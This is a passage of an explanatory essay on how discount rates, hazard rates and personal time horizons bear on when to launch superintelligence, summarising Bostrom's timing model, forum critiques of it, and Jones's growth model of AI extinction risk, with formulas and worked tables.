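# Discounting, impatience and personal time horizons in the race to build advanced AI

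## What discounting is and how it enters the decision to build AI quickly

Discounting is the practice of giving less weight to a benefit or a harm the later it comes. Economists use it to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. It also bears on the decision AI companies and governments face about how soon to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A developer can launch one early, while the risk of catastrophe is comparatively high, or wait for safety research to reduce the risk. But waiting also delays whatever good the system would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may be available next year, but the disease may kill the patient first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a well-behaved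 superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

Impatience can lead people to build AI quickly, but in some cases in Bostrom's model a higher discount rate delays the launch. A patient developer may also hurry out of fear of a rival. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions.

### Discount rates and hazard rates

At an interest rate of 3 percent, £100 today becomes £103 in a year, so £103 next year has a present value of £100. That is the example in *Debating Climate Economics*, a paper on the dispute described below. The same arithmetic works for things no bank holds, such as lives. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker gives less weight to later benefits and harms. If ρ stays constant, something that happens t years from now gets the weight

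D(t) = e^(−ρt)

and economists call this exponential discounting. Small differences in ρ matter a great deal over decades:

| Discount rate | Weight halves every | 100 lives saved in 50 years count today as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 95 lives |
| 1.5% | 46 years | 47 lives |
| 3% | 23 years | 22 lives |
| 5% | 14 years | 8 lives |

Pure time preference, δ, is the narrower idea of caring less about something only because it happens later, apart from any risk of not living to see it. A benefit that is certain to arrive at time t, and goes to people no richer than people today, gets the weight e^(−δt).

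Deaths and catastrophes need terms of their own. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability per unit of time that the event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Cumulative risk H is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and it fixes the survival probability S, the chance that the event never happens:

- hazard rate: h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), where S(t) is the chance of getting as far as time t
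- cumulative risk: H = ∫ h(t) dt, from now on without end
- survival probability: S = e^(−H)

If the hazard of human extinction stays at 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century and a 37 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years. The cumulative hazard grows without limit, so extinction eventually comes. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1 percent but shrinks by 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard over all time is only 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and humanity has a 90 percent chance of never going extinct.

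Survival and discounting have the same mathematical form, which is one reason people confuse them. With a constant hazard h, the average time until the event is 1/h. Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life of people now alive, which corresponds to a hazard of 2.5 percent a year. Someone who values a benefit only if alive to enjoy it will therefore behave as if ρ were 2.5 percent, even with no pure time preference.

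### The Ramsey equation and the quarrel over climate policy

When the benefits are money or goods, there is another reason to discount them. People in the future will probably be richer, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The Ramsey equation, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, puts the two reasons together:

ρ = δ + γg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and γ is the curvature of utility, a number that says how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With γ = 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With γ = 2 it is worth a quarter as much. (γ will matter again, because growth models use it to work out how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth.)

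The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate policy. In 2006 the British government published a review, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, that called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Stern's team set δ at 0.1 percent a year solely to allow for the possibility of extinction, so their δ was a hazard rate. With γ = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, the Ramsey equation gives Stern's overall rate of 1.4 percent.

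Nordhaus (2006) objected in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that the conclusions depended almost wholly on this choice. To show this, he ran his own model of climate and the economy three times and computed the best price for a ton of carbon in 2005. (He calls δ "the social discount rate", a phrase other economists use for ρ.) The third column below applies the Ramsey equation with growth of 2 percent.

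| δ | γ | Implied ρ | Best carbon price in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, falling slowly | 1 | 5% | $17 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $159 |
| 0.1% | 2.25 | 4.6% | $20 |

Changing δ alone multiplied the price ninefold. The last row uses Stern's δ, but its higher γ brings ρ back up, so the price is very close to Nordhaus's original. The result depends on the sum, ρ. Nordhaus wanted δ and γ to fit observed market returns and savings rates, and Stern's pair did not.

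Nordhaus also thought that near-zero discounting led to absurdities. By Stern's method, it would be worth giving up 15 percent of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove a flaw in the climate that would cost 0.01 percent of output every year starting in 2200. He worried, too, that governments that reasoned this way in military matters might start wars now over speculative technologies three centuries off.

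*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes the two dominant ways of choosing a discount rate for public policy, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Nordhaus argued mostly from market prices and Stern from ethics. The market approach is less useful for a catastrophe that kills people than it is for carbon. The term γg reflects the lower value of an extra pound to a richer person, but it gives no reason to think that a richer person's death matters less. So when lives are at stake, the discount rate depends almost entirely on δ.

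The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in their 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate* that δ should be zero, because distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. At 5 percent a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years, which is hard to justify. People defend discounting on the grounds that the future is uncertain, that our successors will be richer, and that we owe more to those close to us. Cowen and Parfit replied that some of these reasons are good, but that none of them grows at a fixed percentage per year, so a planner should account for each where it applies. If a benefit may never arrive, for example, the planner should multiply its value by the probability that it will, without also discounting it for its date. Parfit had made the case on his own in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981).

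In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen says that most moral philosophers reject a positive δ, but is less sure that they are right. Mogensen suggests they may agree because they neglect agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting, such as a parent's reasons to favour their own child. Parfit had already argued that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms, and an AI catastrophe would be a grave harm. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate on different grounds, namely the chance that something outside the planner's model will make the forecast irrelevant. The rate this supports is usually lower than the rates people show in their behaviour. This defence is close to Stern's approach, and it is compatible with Cowen and Parfit's main point because it discounts for risk rather than for time itself.

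### Changing one's mind as the date approaches

With exponential discounting, the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so a person who plans today to wait will still want to wait when the time comes. In practice, people often change their minds. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) quotes David Hume, who resolved a year ahead to choose the greater good and found a "new inclination to the present good" as the moment drew near.

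Hyperbolic discounting captures this with a rate that falls as the delay grows. The simplest version is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Economists often prefer a shortcut called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives the present a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight of every later date by an extra factor β below 1, so that D(t) = βe^(−ρt) for t > 0.

To see the reversal, suppose a company's AI will be ready in ten years. Launching it then is worth 100, and waiting one more year for safety tests makes it worth 120. With β at 0.75 and ρ at 3 percent, the early launch is worth 56 today and the later one 65, so the board decides to wait. Ten years later, the early launch is worth its full 100 and the later one only 87, so the board launches, even though the risk hasn't changed.

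A board that foresaw this might want to commit itself in advance. Cohen and colleagues say that someone with inconsistent preferences values a binding commitment under three conditions: they at least partly understand their own inconsistency, making the commitment takes little money or effort, and there is little uncertainty that no contract can cover. A promise to delay a launch for safety would probably have the most trouble meeting the last condition.

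But a falling discount rate is not necessarily a weakness. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives it from uncertainty about hazards. Suppose someone thinks the risk of a promised reward disappearing is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent a year. That person should discount the first year at 5 percent. But if the reward is still there after 50 years, the risk was almost certainly zero, and the discount rate should by then be below 0.1 percent.

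### What experiments have measured

Researchers usually measure impatience by having people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. In *Individual discount rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021) pooled these experiments and found a mean discount rate of 33 percent a year, after correcting for publication bias against unexpected results. They also found that people were less patient about health than about money. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimated β, which falls below 1 when people give extra weight to immediate rewards, at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards.

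AI policy should not use the 33 percent rate. At that rate, 100 lives saved in 50 years would count for less than a thousandth of one life today. It is also doubtful that the experiments measure how people weigh present against future welfare. Cohen and colleagues point out that people do not have to spend money on the day they get it, so a choice between two payments partly reflects other things. The prospect of death does not explain the figures, since Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts rates 10 to 100 times lower than the ones researchers observe.

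Measured discount rates are also weak predictors of what a given person will do. They explain less than 5 percent of the differences between people in almost all the behaviour that Cohen and colleagues reviewed. In *Individual Laboratory-Measured Discount Rates Predict Field Behavior*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues compared the discount rates of 555 people with habits such as exercise and smoking. No correlation with a single habit exceeded 0.28, and many were near zero. Age, sex and education predicted these habits no better. If a discount rate measured in a laboratory is such a weak predictor of who smokes, a chief executive's preference for early rewards is a poor guide to how fast that person will build AI.

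### Three things that people call impatience

Pure time preference is impatience in the strict sense. A person without it, who cares about 2060 exactly as much as about today, may still hurry because they doubt they will live that long. A minister who will leave office in three years, or an investor who plans to sell in five, has a short time horizon (the period whose results a person or institution takes into account) but may be neither old nor impatient by temperament.

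Different reasons for discounting can have very different effects on when a developer launches. Tannira and Bettencourt's rule is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two are equal. Suppose another year of safety work would cut the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 16 percent. The chance of success would then grow by about 5 percent, from 80 to 84 percent. A developer with a pure time preference of 1 percent would wait. Adding 2.5 percent for the chance of dying brings the discount rate to 3.5 percent, which still favours waiting. But if the developer also expects to keep the job for about four more years and cares only about what happens before leaving, that adds a hazard of 25 percent a year, and the developer would launch at once.

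The example counts a catastrophe as no reward and leaves out the years of ordinary life that people would lose, which is why every kind of impatience favours speed in it. It also treats the end of a career like the end of a life, which is right only for someone indifferent to what happens afterwards. An investor who sells at a price that already reflects the distant future, for example, has a reason to care about that future.

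Outsiders will find these motives hard to tell apart. Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth in rewards looks just like a higher discount rate, so a company may be rushing only because it believes further safety work no longer brings a benefit. Fear of a competitor has a similar effect because it adds the hazard that the prize will be gone, and they note that researchers rarely model such strategic hazards.

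### Whose future counts

A discount rate sets how much weight future welfare gets, but the decision also depends on whose welfare is included. The person-affecting view includes only the interests of people who exist now, while the impersonal view also includes the lives of people who may exist later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for his calculations and leaves the impersonal one for future work. He warns in a note to the posted version that other important factors affect which timing would be best all things considered.

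The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay depends heavily on whether future people count. As a rough estimate, at 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or some 0.75 percent of those now alive. If a successful launch would have saved them all and only present people count, the delay saves lives on balance when it lowers the probability of universal death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If future people also count, and there will be a hundred times as many of them as there are people today, a reduction of less than 0.01 percentage points is enough.

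Discounting narrows this gap. If welfare stays level forever, a discount rate of 3 percent a year puts 95 percent of the total weight on the next hundred years, compared with less than 10 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. Someone who holds the impersonal view but discounts welfare at 3 percent may therefore make much the same choices as someone who gives future generations no weight.

Bostrom allows that progress toward superintelligence may come through many incremental advances and deployments rather than a single launch. As of December 2026, superintelligence has not been built, and frontier development looks more like the incremental path. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their competitors, several of them Chinese, train one general-purpose model after another. For each model, they decide when to begin training, when to let their own staff use it and when to release it to the public. At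 each point, they can go slower to do more safety work.

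## When impatience hastens the launch of superintelligence and when it delays it

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient. Each day without the operation carries a small risk of death, and over the months those risks add up. Surgery carries a much larger risk on the day it is done, but offers years of better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which people who warn that AI could kill everyone sometimes use, because refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe, but people alive today would still be at risk of death without superintelligence.

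### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching at all. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

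(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Developers have a third option, which is to wait while safety research lowers the risk.

### The launch threshold

Bostrom's timing model turns the same lifespans into hazard rates and adds safety progress, discounting and the quality of life:

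- m0 = 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, is the hazard rate of death before launch
- m1 = 1/1,400, or 0.07 percent a year, is the hazard rate of death after a successful launch
- q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after launch
- p is the probability that a launch would kill everyone, which starts at p0 and falls at rate r, so that p(t) = p0e^(−rt)
- ρ is the discount rate, which here consists only of pure time preference, because m0 already covers the chance of dying first

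If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

A successful launch is worth C = q1/(m1 + ρ) to each person who lives to see it. With no discounting and no change in quality, C is simply 1,400 years. Now consider waiting a little longer when the risk stands at p. Per year of waiting, people gain a year of ordinary life, worth q0, and a safer launch, worth rpC. They lose (m0 + ρ)(1 − p)C, because some of them die first and the rest value the prize less for its coming later. Waiting pays until the loss catches up with the gain, which happens at the launch threshold:

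p* = [(m0 + ρ) − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)] / (m0 + ρ + r)

If the risk is already at or below p*, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise the best wait is t* = (1/r) ln(p0/p*).

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, no discounting and no change in quality of life, waiting a year is worthwhile at a risk of 20 percent. The wait loses 28 years of expected life but gains 30.5, made up of 1 year of ordinary life and 29.5 years from greater safety. At a risk of 18 percent, it loses 28.7 years and gains only 27.6, so waiting is not worthwhile. The threshold is 18.6 percent.

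The table gives the threshold for different rates of safety progress, computed from the formula.

| Share of risk removed each year | p*, no discounting | p*, ρ = 3% | p*, ρ = 3%, life ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% | 94% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 80% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 32% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 6.9% |

The top row, where waiting brings no extra safety, has the same 97 percent figure as the now-or-never choice. Anyone who expects safety research to make steady progress should demand a far lower risk before launch, even if they care only about living as long as possible.

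The best wait is longest when safety work progresses at an intermediate rate. With an initial risk of 80 percent and no discounting, Bostrom finds that launching at once is best if safety work removes 0.1 percent of the risk a year, because waiting achieves so little. The best wait is 14.3 years at 1 percent a year and 13.8 years at 10 percent. At 90 percent it is under two years, because most of the risk is soon removed.

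People who reran the model every year would eventually find that they should launch, because the risk keeps falling toward a fixed threshold. One commenter on the paper had worried that they would always find that they should wait another few years.

### When impatience means waiting longer

Impatience can delay launch if life afterwards would be longer but no better. With an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the best wait is 0.7 years without discounting, 2.6 years at a discount rate of 3 percent and 3.8 years at 5 percent.

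This happens because a launch that only lengthens life gives people nothing extra in the next few years. The benefit comes in the centuries after they would otherwise have died. At a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 expected years shrink to the equivalent of 33, while the 40 years they already expect shrink only to 18. The danger of the launch is immediate, so discounting barely reduces its weight.

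If life also gets better, the reward starts at launch, so each year of waiting postpones it. The next table gives the best wait in years for an initial risk of 50 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent.

| Discount rate | Life no better | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

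The quality of later life barely affects the launch timing without discounting, because 1,400 years are already worth far more than 40. Discounting makes quality matter a great deal, and at the higher quality levels impatience shortens the wait.

Bostrom notes that the effect changes direction when the gain in quality is "sufficiently large". He doesn't say how large, but it follows from his formula with a little calculus. The derivative of p* with respect to ρ has the same sign as

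r(1 − q0/q1) − (q0/q1)(m0 − m1)

so a higher discount rate raises the threshold, and brings the launch forward, when

q1/q0 − 1 > (m0 − m1)/r

The left side is the proportional gain in quality. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, the right side is 0.23, so impatience hastens the launch if life would become more than 23 percent better. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, life would have to become about 240 percent better, or 3.4 times as good as now. The discount rate drops out of the condition, so slight and strong impatience shift the launch date in the same direction.

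In the earlier example of a developer who expects to leave the job in four years, every kind of impatience favoured speed. That example is the extreme case of this formula, where ordinary life has no value compared with the prize and q0/q1 is zero.

A gain of 23 percent is a low threshold for people who expect superintelligence to end disease and poverty. If they also expect moderate safety progress, impatience should make them hurry. But the model assumes the better life begins at once. If new medicines and wealth took ten years to reach people, an impatient person would have less reason to rush. An impatient person who mainly hopes to live for centuries should be in less of a hurry than a patient person with the same hope.

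### What a day of delay costs

Bostrom's case for speed rests on the 170,000 people who die every day, but his model assumes a 2.5 percent annual risk of death, which would mean about 560,000 deaths a day if applied to everyone alive. The real death rate is about 0.75 percent a year. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now.

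This matters most for short delays. With 10 percent yearly progress, no discounting and no change in quality, using the real death rate in the formula lowers the risk threshold for launching at once from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The threshold would then rise as today's population aged, but at an initial risk of 20 percent the best wait would still be several years instead of eight months. So with a more realistic pattern of deaths, the person-affecting view supports considerably more patience than the published tables suggest.

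### Risk aversion over years of life

The model so far values 1,400 years at exactly 35 times 40 years. Most people don't think that way. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom allows for this with a utility function in which extra years lose value as a life gets longer:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here x is the expected number of discounted, quality-adjusted years of life, and γ measures the curvature of utility over those years instead of over consumption. He uses values of γ from 0.15 to 0.35, with 0.26 in the middle, based on studies in health economics. At 0.26, a person would take the coin toss only if the chance of heads were at least 60 percent.

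Risk aversion delays the launch modestly. With 3 percent discounting, life twice as good and 10 percent yearly progress, it lengthens the wait from zero to 1.1 years when the initial risk is 20 percent, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the initial risk is 50 percent.

These values of γ are low. Nordhaus used values between 1 and 2.25 in his runs on climate policy, though he applied them to consumption. By the same kind of arithmetic as in the now-or-never choice, a γ of 0.26 lowers the 97 percent limit only to 93 percent, but a γ of 0.9 would lower it to 30 percent. Someone who feels that a life of ordinary length is nearly enough would accept much less danger than the limits in Bostrom's tables.

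### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety research may not progress steadily. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent a year for the next year, which together remove nearly half of it. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent a year after that.

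He works out the best pause between having such a system and deploying it, assuming a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good and a γ of 0.26. If the system existed today and safety progress slowed to 5 percent after the burst, the best pause would be 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20 or 50 percent and 6.3 years for 80 percent. Most of the best pauses in his eight scenarios are 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which are the points when the assumed rate of progress drops. The results therefore depend largely on his schedule of safety progress, which is a guess.

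Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the time before the system exists. Suppose it would normally take five years, safety would improve by 5 percent a year in the meantime, and a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk. The best course is to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching, 3.7 years ahead of the normal date. Hurrying helps because it brings forward the period in which safety research is most productive. The best launch date falls after the normal date only when the risk is very high. At 80 percent in the same scenario, it is 2.2 years later.

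He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Its weakness is that hurrying is easier than pausing. He estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would need the cooperation of competitors. A company that hurries and then finds it can't pause has given up years of safety work for nothing.

The best pause also depends on ordinary death rates. If weaker AI systems helped people make biological weapons or set off a war, and the death rate doubled, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. A treatment for ageing would lengthen the best pause. In the simple timing model, if m0 fell to m1 and life after launch were no better, the threshold would be zero, so no risk would be worth taking. In the version with a burst of progress, a 50 percent initial risk would then justify a pause of 6.3 years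 at 3 percent discounting and 14.9 years at 1.5 percent.

When Bostrom posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a critic asked why he had given no probability for such a treatment when so much depended on it. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said that it had been slow so far and that the treatments might be expensive. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, which he took as another reason to pause late instead of early. He still gave no probability, so the tables that favour a quick launch assume that nothing else will lengthen people's lives much in the meantime.

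### Letting tests decide

In these models the developer knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops that assumption in another version, where the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth, the developer runs a test. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so it will usually fail at 90 percent risk and pass at 20 percent. The developer can use these tests to identify a very dangerous system, but not to distinguish a fairly safe one from a very safe one.

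The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the test results, rather than fix a date in advance. Testing can delay or hasten the launch. When the system is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent, because developers can stop waiting once a system has passed enough tests. Expected utility rises in every scenario, though by less than 4 percent. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

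### Whose needs come first

The averages hide differences between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, so they should prefer an earlier date. The old and sick also have less time to wait for a safer launch. Bostrom says people with high discount rates should prefer an earlier date too, but under his own formula this is true only if life after launch would be sufficiently better than life before it.

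Many philosophers and economists are prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that they should favour an earlier launch than the averages suggest. His conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If having few years left is a misfortune, the old get extra weight and the launch should come earlier. The launch should come much later on what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. The young then get the extra weight, because a failed launch could take decades they were counting on, while the old would lose little.

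Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He suspects it appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

Concern for relatives doesn't clearly favour an earlier or a later launch. Grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, and young people may want to launch sooner for the sake of their parents. Bostrom thinks these two effects roughly cancel out.

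### Pauses that go wrong

A pause may also fail to bring the expected safety benefits. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Work could move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously fast once it ended. If people paused too early and saw no benefit, they might refuse to pause again when it mattered. One commenter replied that many of these describe a failed pause, and so are reasons to design one well. That is fair, but anyone deciding whether to call for a pause still has to consider how likely it is to fail.

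A pause might also never end. In the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting, the board planned to wait but launched too soon because the reward was immediate. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the same tendency could lead people to keep putting off a launch when the danger is immediate, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water.

Suppose a launch brings an immediate loss of 20, for the risk of disaster, and later benefits worth 25. With β at 0.75, launching today is worth −20 + 0.75 × 25 = −1.25, so the people in charge decide against it. Launching next year is worth 0.75 × (25 − 20) = 3.75, before any ordinary discounting, so they promise to do it then. A year later they face the same figures and put it off again.

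Bostrom points out that the launch could be delayed endlessly even if nobody's preferences were inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each group may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and worries more about cases where a single dominant developer or an international body controls the date.

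### Counting future people

All these results cover only people who exist now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. For example, if a good future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it from 80 to 81 percent is worth a delay of about 12 million years, provided nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. On the person-affecting view, even a century's delay would be too long, because nearly everyone it was meant to benefit would be dead.

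Even partial concern for future generations can change the best launch date. A commenter on Bostrom's post reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best selfish wait is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years. The risk at launch is then about 6 percent, compared with about 19 percent after eight months. A small sacrifice reduces the risk this much because life expectancy changes only slowly around the launch date that maximizes it.

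Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to taking the person-affecting view as a starting point. He said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought the paper often stated its conclusions as if they held on any view. Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view to be correct, but treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each ethical theory has some influence. He thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He added that governments come closer to serving living citizens than all possible future people. They spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave large debts behind.

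Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends with the present generation. The rerun of the model supports him, because a concern for humanity's future worth a tenth of a person's life expectancy lengthens the wait from months to a decade. Most people probably care about humanity's future somewhat, so the published tables are a poor guide to what they would choose, even if they care much more about themselves and their families than about anyone in the year 3000.

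Another commenter, Barnett, welcomed the paper and wanted to go further. He argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He distrusts arguments from future generations because there could be so many future people, more than 10^23, that the interests of everyone alive today would count for almost nothing. That is a serious objection to giving each possible person equal weight, but not to giving future people limited weight, as the 10 percent sacrifice does. Barnett also acknowledged that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Other commenters pointed out that faster AI development could harm living people too, for instance through mass unemployment or concentration of power.

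### What the calculation leaves out

Living people also want things that a count of healthy years doesn't measure. The researcher Jan Kulveit gave three examples: they want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for parents offsets concern for children, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had put off. That wish is the one most likely to change the timing, so he did not answer Kulveit's main point.

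The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, most people's preferences are far from the ones in the model. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence. The surgery analogy is weakest on consent, because a developer, unlike a heart patient, would be choosing for everyone.

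Kulveit had similarly complained that the patient's own wishes play no part in the analysis. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the risks, and that the same analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. He expects the actual decision to come from processes that are not fully legitimate, and asks how people might influence them for the better. His reply explains why the calculation could be worth doing, but does not establish that anyone has the right to act on it.

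A commenter raised a separate objection to the 97 percent figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the commenter argued, the now-or-never rule would make it acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to advance is not. The commenter pointed out that developers would also launch at high risk under the later models. With an initial risk of 50 percent and 5 percent yearly progress, for example, the basic timing model has them launch at a 32 percent risk of killing everyone.

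Commenters questioned two further assumptions in the models, that death is the worst outcome and that everyone shares in the benefits of success. If a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude or worse, the loss would be greater than the years of ordinary life in the formula, and the threshold would be lower. If only a few thousand rich people gained the extra centuries, average life expectancy would barely rise, so there would be almost no benefit to offset the risk.

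Some critics were more concerned about how others would use the paper. Haggstrom fears that it will encourage leaders such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who he believes is driven more by glory and ambition than by money. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and "swift to harbor" as arguments for speed and leave out the assumptions behind them. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He says in the paper that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

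## How much extinction risk growth models accept in exchange for faster growth

In Bostrom's model, the benefit is mostly extra years of life. Growth economists usually focus on higher consumption instead and ask how much danger it is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as it runs but might kill everyone in any given year, and he asks when to switch it off. The paper was published in a journal in 2024, and most later work on the subject builds on it.

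### How long to run a risky AI

The simple model has three parts:

- while the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, so after T years it is c = c0e^(gT)
- the hazard rate of extinction is h (Jones writes δ), so the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT)
- survivors then consume c forever, which gives each of N people a utility of u(c) a year, discounted at ρ

Jones also assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. A social planner, economists' name for an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare, chooses T to maximize

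W(T) = e^(−hT) × (N/ρ) × u(c0e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer puts a fraction h of all future welfare at risk, and raises consumption by a fraction g. The planner should stop when the two balance:

h × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by h and by c × u′(c) gives the stopping condition:

v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/h

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, and the planner switches the AI off once v(c) reaches g/h. The discount rate doesn't affect this threshold, because the gains and losses both start immediately and last forever. Only the ratio g/h affects how much total risk the planner accepts, so an AI with twice the growth and twice the hazard would run for half as long at the same total risk.

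Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life, which is what people collectively pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they pay $10 million per life saved, roughly the figure American agencies use. Dividing that by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left gives $250,000 a year. This is about six times the $40,000 Jones takes as consumption per person, so v is about 6 today.

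Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and tries hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year, which he calls "completely made up". At a hazard of 1 percent, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
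| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a hazard of 2 percent, g/h is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5, so the planner never switches the AI on for any γ in the table.

That "never" is sensitive to the value of v. In later work Jones puts consumption per person at $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5. With logarithmic utility, the planner would then run the more dangerous AI for about five years and accept a 10 percent risk of extinction.

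### Why curvature matters so much

Jones's utility function for γ above 1 is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

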